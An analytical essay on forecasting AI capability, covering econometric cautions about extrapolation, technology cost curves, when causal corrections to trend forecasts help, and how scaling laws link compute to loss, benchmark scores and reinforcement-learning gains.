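A sales manager usually has to judge a single event, but economists have tried to estimate how several causes determine a quantity and to forecast from the whole set of equations. Two famous results from that work seem to support opposite advice.

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relations fitted to past data stop holding when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the gain in employment disappears. Lucas accepted that such equations could forecast well in the short term while policy stayed the same, but he argued that predicting the effect of a new policy requires knowing why people behave as they do, which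 a fitted relation does not show.

AI developers adapt too. If a relation between compute and capability was fitted while compute was growing quickly, it reflects a period when developers could often solve a problem by spending more. If compute became scarce, they might put more effort into efficiency or train different kinds of models, and the fitted relation would then exaggerate the slowdown. It would understate the slowdown if efficiency gains slowed too.

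The other result comes from Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). They tested the leading models, which explained exchange rates by causes such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates, by forecasting the dollar's value one to 12 months ahead. They re-estimated the models as each month's data arrived and used the actual future values of the causes, which no real forecaster would have. A forecast of no change still did at least as well. The fault therefore lay in the estimated relations, not in bad predictions of the inputs.

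This is a serious warning for anyone who expects an accurate compute forecast to yield an accurate capability forecast, but exchange rates are an especially hard case. Traders act on news as soon as they have it, so today's rate already reflects most of what anyone knows about the causes, and a model can add little. Armstrong and Collopy used exchange rates as their example of a series whose causes push in an unknown direction. AI capability, by contrast, has a strong trend, and at least the direction of its main causes is clear.

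Michael Clements and David Hendry explained in *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later work why even a correct causal model can forecast less accurately than a crude extrapolation. Suppose that y = 10 + 2x plus some noise, and that x rises by one each year, so y rises by two. Then something outside the model raises the constant from 10 to 20. A forecaster who knows x and its effect perfectly but keeps forecasting 10 + 2x is ten too low every year until someone re-estimates the constant. A forecaster who just adds two to the latest value is ten too low in the year of the break but about right afterwards, because the latest value then includes the increase.

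The remedy is to keep the model but add its latest error to the next forecast. In the example this gives:

next y = latest y + 2 × (change in x)

The cause now determines only the predicted change. If x stops rising, this forecast levels off at once, while the crude extrapolation goes on adding two. However, noise in the latest value now enters the forecast. If the noise has variance s² and the constant has shifted by d, the mean squared error is s² + d² without the remedy and 2s² with it, so the remedy reduces the error when the shift is larger than the typical noise.

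A causal correction to a baseline forecast already has this form, because it starts from the latest measured capability and uses the cause only to adjust what comes next. The corrected forecast therefore includes a jump in level like the one that came with reasoning models, which a forecast computed from training compute alone would keep missing. It does not account for a change in slope, which reasoning models also brought.

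### Technologies that improve steadily

Technology costs resemble AI capability more closely than exchange rates do, because many of them fall at a fairly constant percentage rate for decades. There are two standard ways to extrapolate them. The general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, gives a baseline forecast. Wright's law adds a causal explanation, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles because producers learn from experience.

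Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two formulas and four others in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production histories for 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a history and forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with explaining why the two perform so similarly. If cost falls at a continuous rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g, then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g. Both laws then fit equally well and give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at g.

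Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when production growth changes. Suppose cost has been falling at 10% a year while production grew at 40%, and production growth then drops to 20%. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling at 10% a year and reaches 37% of today's level after ten years. Under Wright's law, it now falls at 5% a year and reaches 61%. Production grew steadily in most of the 62 histories, so the comparison could barely test the case where knowing the cause would matter. A good fit also doesn't prove that production drives cost, since falling costs attract buyers and raise production too. A forecaster who ties capability to compute has a similar problem.

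Farmer and Lafond asked how far such extrapolations can be trusted in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift and tested this on 53 technologies. If the yearly shocks are independent with variance s², and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data, the variance of the error h years ahead is:

s² (h + h²/m)

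The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which the forecaster multiplies by the length of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which widens the band. Forecast errors across the 53 technologies followed the predicted pattern well. The sample excluded technologies without a clear improvement trend, so the result applies to trends that had lasted.

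Under the formula, the typical error of a two-year forecast is 30% larger with 19 months of data, about what was available for reasoning models by April 2026, than with six years of equally noisy data. For a one-year forecast it is 18% larger. Armstrong and colleagues advise using the longest series of valid data, and cite a model that predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from 30. When there is good evidence that the process has changed, however, the older data are no longer valid in this sense, and leaving them out seems worth the modestly wider error band.

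### A limit that kept receding and one that held

For years the International Energy Agency's scenarios showed yearly additions of solar power levelling off soon, but additions kept growing. *The Economist* reported in 2024 that the agency had expected world capacity to rise from 23 gigawatts in 2009 to 244 by 2030, a level it passed in 2016. The agency's path implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth through 2016 was about 40% a year. The agency based these scenarios on assumptions about policy and did not present them as its best guess, though many readers took them for forecasts. A plain extrapolation of capacity would have been far more accurate.

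Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* discusses solar power together with the United Nations' birth rate projections, which repeatedly showed declines about to level off in countries where birth rates then kept falling. In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend could not last forever, but they had no good way to tell when it would end. Adjusting a forecast for a trend's end can be worse than leaving it unadjusted if the assumed date is wrong.

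Astral Codex Ten applies the rule of thumb that a trend will last as long again as it already has only to trends whose causes are unknown. In the rule's simplest version, a trend that is t years old has a s/(t + s) chance of ending within the next s years. As of December 2026, counting AI's current trend from 2019 gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 gives 47%, so the forecaster still has to choose a start date.

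In late 2004, lowering the extrapolated trend in processor clock speeds would have made a ten-year forecast more accurate. Intel's fastest chip for personal computers ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, so speeds had doubled about every two years. Another decade at that pace would have led to roughly 100 gigahertz, but the fastest chips on sale in 2014 ran at four or five gigahertz.

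The reason is heat. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. When engineers shrank every dimension by a factor of k, capacitance and voltage also fell by a factor of k, and the clock could run k times faster. Power per transistor and transistor area then both fell by a factor of k², so heat per unit of area stayed the same. By the early 2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With voltage fixed, the same shrinking and speeding up leaves power per transistor unchanged and multiplies heat per unit of area by k², which is a doubling with each generation of chips because k was about 1.4.

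Engineers could do this calculation before the trend broke. In 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that if existing trends continued, chips would within a few years produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Intel still planned for higher speeds until 2004, when it cancelled a four-gigahertz Pentium 4. The solar forecasters had no comparable way to estimate roughly when a known quantity would reach a known limit.

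The correction would have been right only for clock speed. Transistors continued to shrink, and chipmakers used them to put several processors on one chip, so total computing performance kept rising. A forecaster who had applied the heat limit to total performance would have predicted far too sharp a slowdown. The airspeed record also kept rising for a time after propellers reached their limit, because jets replaced them. It stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine.

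## Tests a causal correction should pass

Engineers could have corrected the clock-speed trend because they knew that voltage would soon stop falling and what this would do to the heat of a chip. People who forecast AI rarely know as much about its drivers. Six conditions determine whether they know enough for a correction to help:

1. A driver will leave its past growth path before the date of the forecast.
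2. The forecaster knows the driver's effect on capability from more than the fact that both grew together.
3. The driver's future is easier to predict than capability itself.
4. Other drivers will not make up the difference.
5. The fitted trend does not already include the change.
6. The expected effect is larger than the noise in the baseline.

A correction that fails one of these tests may still be useful, but the forecaster should apply less of it. The forecaster can calculate how much less with simple algebra.

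### How much of a correction to apply

Suppose the baseline overshoots the time horizon by two doublings. Lowering it by two doublings removes the error, and lowering it by one or three leaves an error of one doubling. Lowering it by four turns the overshoot into an equally large undershoot. A correction in the right direction therefore helps as long as it is less than twice the right size.

The forecaster does not know the right size, so the useful question is what works on average. Let d be the true departure from the trend, in doublings, with mean zero and variance T. The forecaster's estimate is d + e, where the error e is independent of d and has mean zero and variance S. If the forecaster applies a share w of the estimate, the remaining error is (1 − w)d − we, and its mean square is:

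(1 − w)²T + w²S

Making no correction (w = 0) leaves T, and making the full correction (w = 1) leaves S, so the full correction beats none only if S is less than T. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best share:

w = T / (T + S)

This leaves a mean squared error of TS/(T + S), which is smaller than both T and S. The table shows the results when the true departure is typically two doublings (T = 4). All errors are root mean squares, in doublings.

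| Error of the estimate | Forecast error, no correction | Forecast error, full correction | Best share | Forecast error, best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 31% | 1.7 |

Even the poor estimate in the last row has some value. If a forecaster calculates from it that the trend will overshoot by three doublings, they should lower the forecast by about 0.9 doublings.

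If the estimate is also too high by b on average, S + b² replaces S in these formulas. With T = 4 and S = 1, a bias of two doublings makes the full correction worse than no correction and cuts the best share from 80% to 44%. A forecaster who knows the bias can subtract it. Averaging several forecasts will not remove it if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, because averaging reduces S but leaves b² unchanged.

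A forecaster can also exaggerate every effect by the same factor. If the estimate is 2d + e, the full correction leaves a mean squared error of T + S, which is never better than making no correction, even if the forecaster is right about the direction and timing of every change.

### Why each condition matters

A cause that carries on as before is no reason to correct a trend. The formula that Whitfill and colleagues use for their forecast makes this explicit:

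future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the ratio is one and the result is the baseline. Many true statements about what drives AI progress likewise don't justify a correction, because they describe conditions that the trend already reflects. For example, chips have been improving throughout the years that produced the trend, and good ideas may have been getting harder to find over the same period.

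The change also has to come soon enough to affect the forecast. If investment in training kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $9.5 trillion in ten years. This growth has to slow at some point, but that alone is very little reason to adjust a forecast for the next two years.

The conditions about the driver's effect and its predictability both concern S. Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, which leaves compute four doublings below trend after four years. In the scaling law of Whitfill and colleagues, each doubling of compute adds about 0.45 doublings to the time horizon if algorithms stay the same, so the horizon ends up 1.8 doublings below trend. If departures of this size are typical, T is 1.8², or about 3.2.

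An error of one doubling in the compute forecast then causes an error of 0.45 doublings in the horizon. If the effect per doubling is uncertain by 0.15, this adds an error of 4 × 0.15, or 0.6. The squares of these two errors add up to an S of about 0.56, and the best share is 85%. If the effect is uncertain by 0.4 instead, S rises to about 2.8 and the best share falls to 54%. In this example, a better estimate of the effect would help more than a better forecast of compute.

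Algorithmic efficiency is a poor candidate for a correction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of its past growth, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It is hard to say how much the growth rate will change without knowing what it has been. This uncertainty would not matter if the rate stayed the same, since the baseline already includes that rate, whatever it was.

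A correction can be right about one driver and still make the forecast wrong, because other drivers may offset the change. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year while efficiency growth rises from threefold to sixfold, effective compute still grows 12-fold a year. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR predicted a partial offset of this kind, in which limits on compute would slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat and developers would respond by investing more in algorithms.

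Something similar may already have happened. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation. A forecaster who had foreseen the slow growth in compute and cut the capability forecast in proportion would have predicted too little improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers disclose little about the compute they use.

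A forecaster can easily count the same change twice without noticing when the baseline uses recent data. Suppose progress sped up to 1.9 times its old rate six months ago, and the forecaster draws a line from the first to the last point of the past two years. That line already rises at about 1.2 times the old rate, so the remaining correction is a factor of 1.55, not 1.9. Similarly, a trend fitted only to reasoning models already includes the effect of inventing them and needs no further increase for it.

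Noise affects the forecast with or without the correction, so it does not change the best share, but it does determine whether the correction is worth making. At one doubling every seven months, the baseline predicts 3.4 doublings in two years. Halving compute growth today would leave the horizon 1.7 doublings short of that if efficiency gains slow in proportion, or about 1.0 short if they do not slow. After six months the shortfall would be only 0.4 or 0.2 doublings, while METR's measurements are uncertain by a doubling or more. A correction that small may be right on average, but it will rarely change a decision, and it will be impossible to tell from the outcome whether it was justified.

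### The identification problem

Compute, data, algorithms and the number of researchers have all grown roughly exponentially, and so has the time horizon. This makes it impossible to work out each driver's effect from the trend alone, which economists call an *identification problem*. Suppose the horizon grows by h doublings a year, compute by c and research staff by r. If a doubling of compute adds A doublings to the horizon and a doubling of staff adds B, then:

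h = A × c + B × r

When all three growth rates are constant, each new year of data gives the same equation. That equation has two unknowns, A and B, so infinitely many pairs of values fit.

A horizon might grow by 1.7 doublings a year while compute grows by two and research staff by one. Crediting all of the horizon's growth to compute (A = 0.85, B = 0) fits the past perfectly, and so does crediting more than half of it to researchers (A = 0.35, B = 1), but the two can predict very different future growth.

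| What happens next | All credit to compute | Credit shared with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Compute growth halves | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Staff stops growing | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Both growth rates halve | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If only compute slows, a 64-fold increase in the horizon takes 7.1 years under one division and 4.4 under the other. The two divisions give the same forecast when the drivers keep moving together. A forecaster can therefore ignore the difference while the baseline needs no correction, or if one shock, such as a fall in investment, slows every driver alike.

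Whitfill and colleagues attribute all horizon growth to compute in their main model. In an appendix they add OpenAI's staff, which grew only 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This suggests that leaving out human staff makes little difference, but they take the weights in this calculation from other work without testing them. They also acknowledge that their comparison of model families cannot distinguish their theory from others in which compute has the same constant effect. The result could change much more if AI systems began to supply research labour, since their number could grow far faster than a company's staff.

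The problem is worse in real data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. They based the estimate on how four AI companies changed their mix of the two as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When the elasticity is above one, extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute. When it is near zero, extra labour achieves almost nothing on its own.

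Two models fitted to the same 27 yearly observations give very different elasticities. If research depends on the raw amount of compute, the elasticity is 2.58. If it depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of 2.58 makes it possible for AI researchers to speed up progress explosively without more chips, while one of −0.10 makes this very unlikely.

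The model based on large experiments accounts for 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the other model, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of that regression, which would improve the fit even if the model were wrong.

Comparing models from the same year can give biased estimates of algorithmic progress. These models differ in compute and share the same published knowledge, but companies that train larger models may also have better algorithms. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that the estimates are then too low, and that they are too high if better algorithms go with less compute. Epoch AI accepts that, because of this bias, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times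 slower than one of its own estimates.

To separate the drivers' effects, researchers need to see one driver change while the others stay the same. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest isolating the role of data, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they invent, and checking whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford that last check at the scale of the best models.

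*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of data. It paired the model designs and training methods published in each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of those years, and trained small models using the combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

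These gains seem to overlap, because the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years, while independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold. If so, the credit due to each depends on which improvement comes first. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* divided credit for progress in image recognition using Shapley values, which average a driver's contribution over every order in which the drivers could have changed. This divides past credit fairly, but a forecaster needs to know what a driver will add given everything already in place. The experiment also used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, and the balance between data and design may be different in large models.

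Periods when the drivers diverged, such as the year of slow growth in training compute that Epoch AI describes, provide evidence at full scale. This evidence is harder to interpret than experimental results because several things change at once. A causal model is more credible if it predicts what happens in such a period in advance than if it is fitted to the data afterwards.

### Forecasting without a causal model

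When no correction passes these tests, a forecaster can assume that the trend will continue for about as long as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommends this rule for anyone who distrusts the available models. He argues that the best method is to understand the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists can when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. AI forecasters understand some of the process, such as the cost of data centres, but not why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of data. Alexander counts the plateau predicted by Ge and colleagues among the failed attempts to predict when a trend would end.

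His 22% chance that AI's trend ends within two years comes from the formula s/(t + s), with t = 7 and s = 2. The formula assumes we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction already past is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The trend ends within the next s years if that fraction is greater than t/(t + s).

Under this assumption the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Alexander uses both "median" and "average". The assumption is a special case of the Pareto distribution, in which a trend that has lasted t years has a (t/(t + s))^k chance of surviving another s years, with k = 1. If k is 2, the average remaining life is seven years, but the median is only 2.9 years and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%. Alexander says he does not know what a Pareto distribution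 means for AI, and the AI data don't determine k.

Critics reply that a trend without a causal explanation is no evidence about whether it will continue. The physicist David Deutsch made this argument in general form in a 2009 talk, comparing the extension of an unexplained trend to an appeal to magic. The critics also say the rule can give absurd answers. For example, it predicts that a car that has driven 100 metres will drive another 100, even if there is a wall ten metres ahead. It also treats every trend as half over, including one that ends the same day.

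The car example is not a good objection to Alexander, since he would use the rule only when nobody can see a wall. A rule about averages can be wrong on a trend's last day, but it has to be right about half the time across many trends. Whether it is depends on the kind of trend. Many technologies have improved steadily for decades, for example, but three years of rising share prices do not reliably predict further rises. A forecaster therefore needs some knowledge of the kind of process that produced the trend, but much less than they would need to size a correction. The critics' argument also applies to anyone who predicts a slowdown without a model.

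The sensible course for a forecaster in this position is to keep the baseline as the central forecast and allow a substantial chance, perhaps 20% to 40% over two years, that the trend changes. The trend could speed up or slow down, so that chance is mainly a reason to widen the error band.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but not for tasks it cannot do at all. He cites AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or image generation. Extrapolating from the abilities in that table would have missed the ones that mattered most in 2025.

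Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. According to Erdil, Acemoglu assumes that language models can affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those is worthwhile, and that automation cuts their cost by about 15%. The calculation is reasonable if the list of tasks stays the same, but Erdil expects it to grow.

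For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil reasons from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life, which AI developers can already match. They still lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take more total computation than developers have already used, which is at most about 10^30 operations, but no more than 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and developers' total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 powers of ten. This gives a 20% chance of success, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

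This gives only a very loose forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in such assumptions can move the forecast date by decades. Erdil's reasoning gives reason to think a task is possible for AI, but S would be far too large to support a correction of a specific size.

The time horizon partly avoids Erdil's objection, because it puts tasks that AI cannot yet do on the same scale as those it can. METR's old trend, extended from February 2025, was two doublings too low by April 2026. Erdil would expect an error in that direction, but a forecast of no change would have been four doublings too low. His objection is stronger for abilities that no such scale covers, including much of robotics, because forecasters have no baseline to correct and must rely on causal reasoning from the start.

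## From compute to capability: what scaling laws justify

A forecaster who knows that compute growth will halve still has to work out how that will affect capability. In the worked example of such a slowdown, a better estimate of compute's effect would have helped more than a better forecast of compute itself. Genewein and colleagues see a similar problem over longer periods, where compute has grown steadily enough to extrapolate but its effect on capability is hard to determine.

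Scaling laws are the main evidence on how compute translates into capability. Most of them describe the *loss*, the error that training reduces. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. To forecast capability, a forecaster also needs to link loss to benchmark scores, and those scores to the length of tasks an agent can complete.

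### From compute to loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the final loss L of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) after training on D tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains even with unlimited model size and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second and third terms are the loss added by a finite model and finite data, respectively. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test this conclusion.

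The published constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

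Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. One sign of a problem was a confidence interval so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, when they had probably done fewer than 500. Another was that their constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had used 20, which is about what the corrected constants imply.

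Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, a budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the corrected constants its loss is:

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

A model ten times as large with ten times the data needs 100 times the compute, and its loss is:

1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862

With 100 times the compute, the loss falls by only 4.4%, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 15.2%. But the part of the loss above the floor E falls by 56%, or by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute. The original constants, which were fitted to largely the same experiments, give a drop about 30% larger, from 1.9209 to 1.8062.

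Near the floor, the curve is so flat that a small error in the loss means a large error in compute. At the larger of the two budgets, lowering the loss by another 1% takes about six times the compute. This helps reconcile two recent results that seem to conflict. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for models of particle physics data, fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The law predicted the loss of five later models, trained with up to 113 times as much compute, with an average error of 0.26% and a largest error of 0.66%.

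In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of scaling experiments and looked for other scaling-law constants that fitted at least as well as those the standard procedure chose. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest budget in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75.

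### Experiments and time trends

Compute, staff and ideas have all grown together over the history of AI, so a time trend is not evidence of what compute causes. A scaling experiment is, because the experimenter can change one input and leave the others alone. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each. The models shared a basic design and a source of text, and the researchers had the same knowledge throughout, so differences in loss had to come from model size and the amount of data.

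The results also led Hoffmann and colleagues to a testable prediction about Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model the company had already trained. They predicted that a model a quarter of its size, trained on four times the data, would be better for the same compute. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of their nine fixed budgets. The comparison tested their advice on dividing a budget more than it tested their prediction of the exact loss. But an extrapolated time trend cannot have this kind of success, because it doesn't predict what would happen if developers acted differently.

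Holding the recipe fixed across model sizes means adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to suit each size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible with four combinations of settings tried at each scale, but it appeared clearly with 64 and became accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, so careless tuning harms small models most. That would make compute look more powerful than it is, because large models would do better partly because they are easier to tune.

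The experiment justifies causal claims only about the model design, training method, data and range of budgets it tested. A new design or training method has its own constants. New data can also change which skills improve with compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained only on general web text improved predictably at general questions, but their scores in programming and mathematics stayed near chance. Grok 4's training compute was far outside the tested range, at more than 160,000 times the largest of the nine budgets. Developers have run bigger experiments since, but they publish few of them.

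The limit on range matters less for a causal correction because the forecaster needs only the difference in loss between two possible future models, not the exact loss of either. If compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, compute after two years is a quarter of what it would have been. Experiments easily cover a fourfold difference in compute, and the slope of the curve changes little across it.

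The restriction to a fixed recipe is more serious. Both of those future models would use methods that nobody has invented yet, and those methods might be different if there were less compute for research. A scaling experiment excludes this indirect effect by design. Forecasters can use it to estimate how a smaller budget affects a model, but not how it affects the research that produces the next recipe.

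### From loss to benchmark scores

The second link would be easy if a model's loss determined its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as they learned from the same data, even if their size and design differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an exception, a 2023 experiment in which models with identical loss performed quite differently on later tasks. Even where loss does determine ability, the forecaster needs to know which score goes with which loss.

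*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast benchmark accuracy before training its largest Llama 3 model. Meta first used small models to relate compute to the log-probability of the correct answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve from log-probability to accuracy. It showed this forecast for only one benchmark, a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the small models used at most 10^22 FLOP and the large one used 3.8 × 10^25. The second step required less extrapolation than the first, because Meta also fitted it to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones.

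*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why forecasts based on scaling laws often fail on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the main wrong answer 0.5%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. The model answers correctly because the right answer is the most probable option. A larger model might give the right answer 4% and the same wrong answer 5%. The probability of the right answer has quadrupled, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now answers incorrectly. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer too.

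Schaeffer and colleagues measured this on 12 benchmarks and five families of models. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to 40% when they counted only the probability shared among the available options, and it fell further for accuracy. Averaging over many questions hides some of the problem. Tasks with free-form answers, like most of METR's, have no short list of wrong options, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

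In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study for a close, roughly linear relation between a simple function of loss and the score, and found one for 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or jumped suddenly. Some relations depended on the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, the trend was clean in one group of experiments but changed direction in another, although the models had been trained on some of the same text.

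The 39% may be too pessimistic for a forecaster, because a task that follows an S-curve counts as irregular in this classification.

Better results are possible when researchers control the whole set-up and skip the intermediate step. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter and related accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

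If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% with ten times the compute, this formula predicts 69% after another tenfold increase. On benchmarks where guessing gives some correct answers, scores were first rescaled so that chance performance was zero. The formula was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much.

In the paper's comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step versions often fitted the small models better than they predicted the large ones, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. In a separate table of all 12 benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, and its error on a set of school mathematics problems was nearly 10%. Extrapolation was reliable only above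 a minimum amount of compute, which differed between tasks.

Forecasters can also improve on the two-step method by using more of the information in the loss, since a single average doesn't show which tokens a model has learned to predict. The learned forecaster in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies measured so far. It predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than S-shaped scaling laws did. Because it needs data from early in a model's training, it is more useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run than to an outsider forecasting models two years away.

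All of these experiments use models straight after pretraining, but the models people use have been trained further. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of these further-trained models with open weights. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, and did this three times. Most periods lasted three months.

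On four of the six benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models above the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share. In hard mathematics the boundary kept rising, so the same amount of compute produced higher scores over time. A boundary that took compute into account had about 21% less forecasting error on average than one that ignored it. This gain is modest, and it was measured over a short period without extrapolating to larger compute budgets. It is also least dependable in mathematics, one of the fields where AI has improved fastest.

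### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which has its own scaling curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They described a model's success rate R on problems it had not trained on with an S-curve:

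R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling on that rate, and C is the compute used for the training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 61%, and B is 1. It reaches 45.5% at C_mid and 58.2% at ten times C_mid. Doubling the compute from there adds only 1.3 points.

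In the study's longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000. But the ceiling depended on the reinforcement learning method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Other changes made the model learn faster without moving the ceiling much, and some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. A flattening curve is therefore good evidence that one method is nearing its limit, but not that progress in the field will slow.

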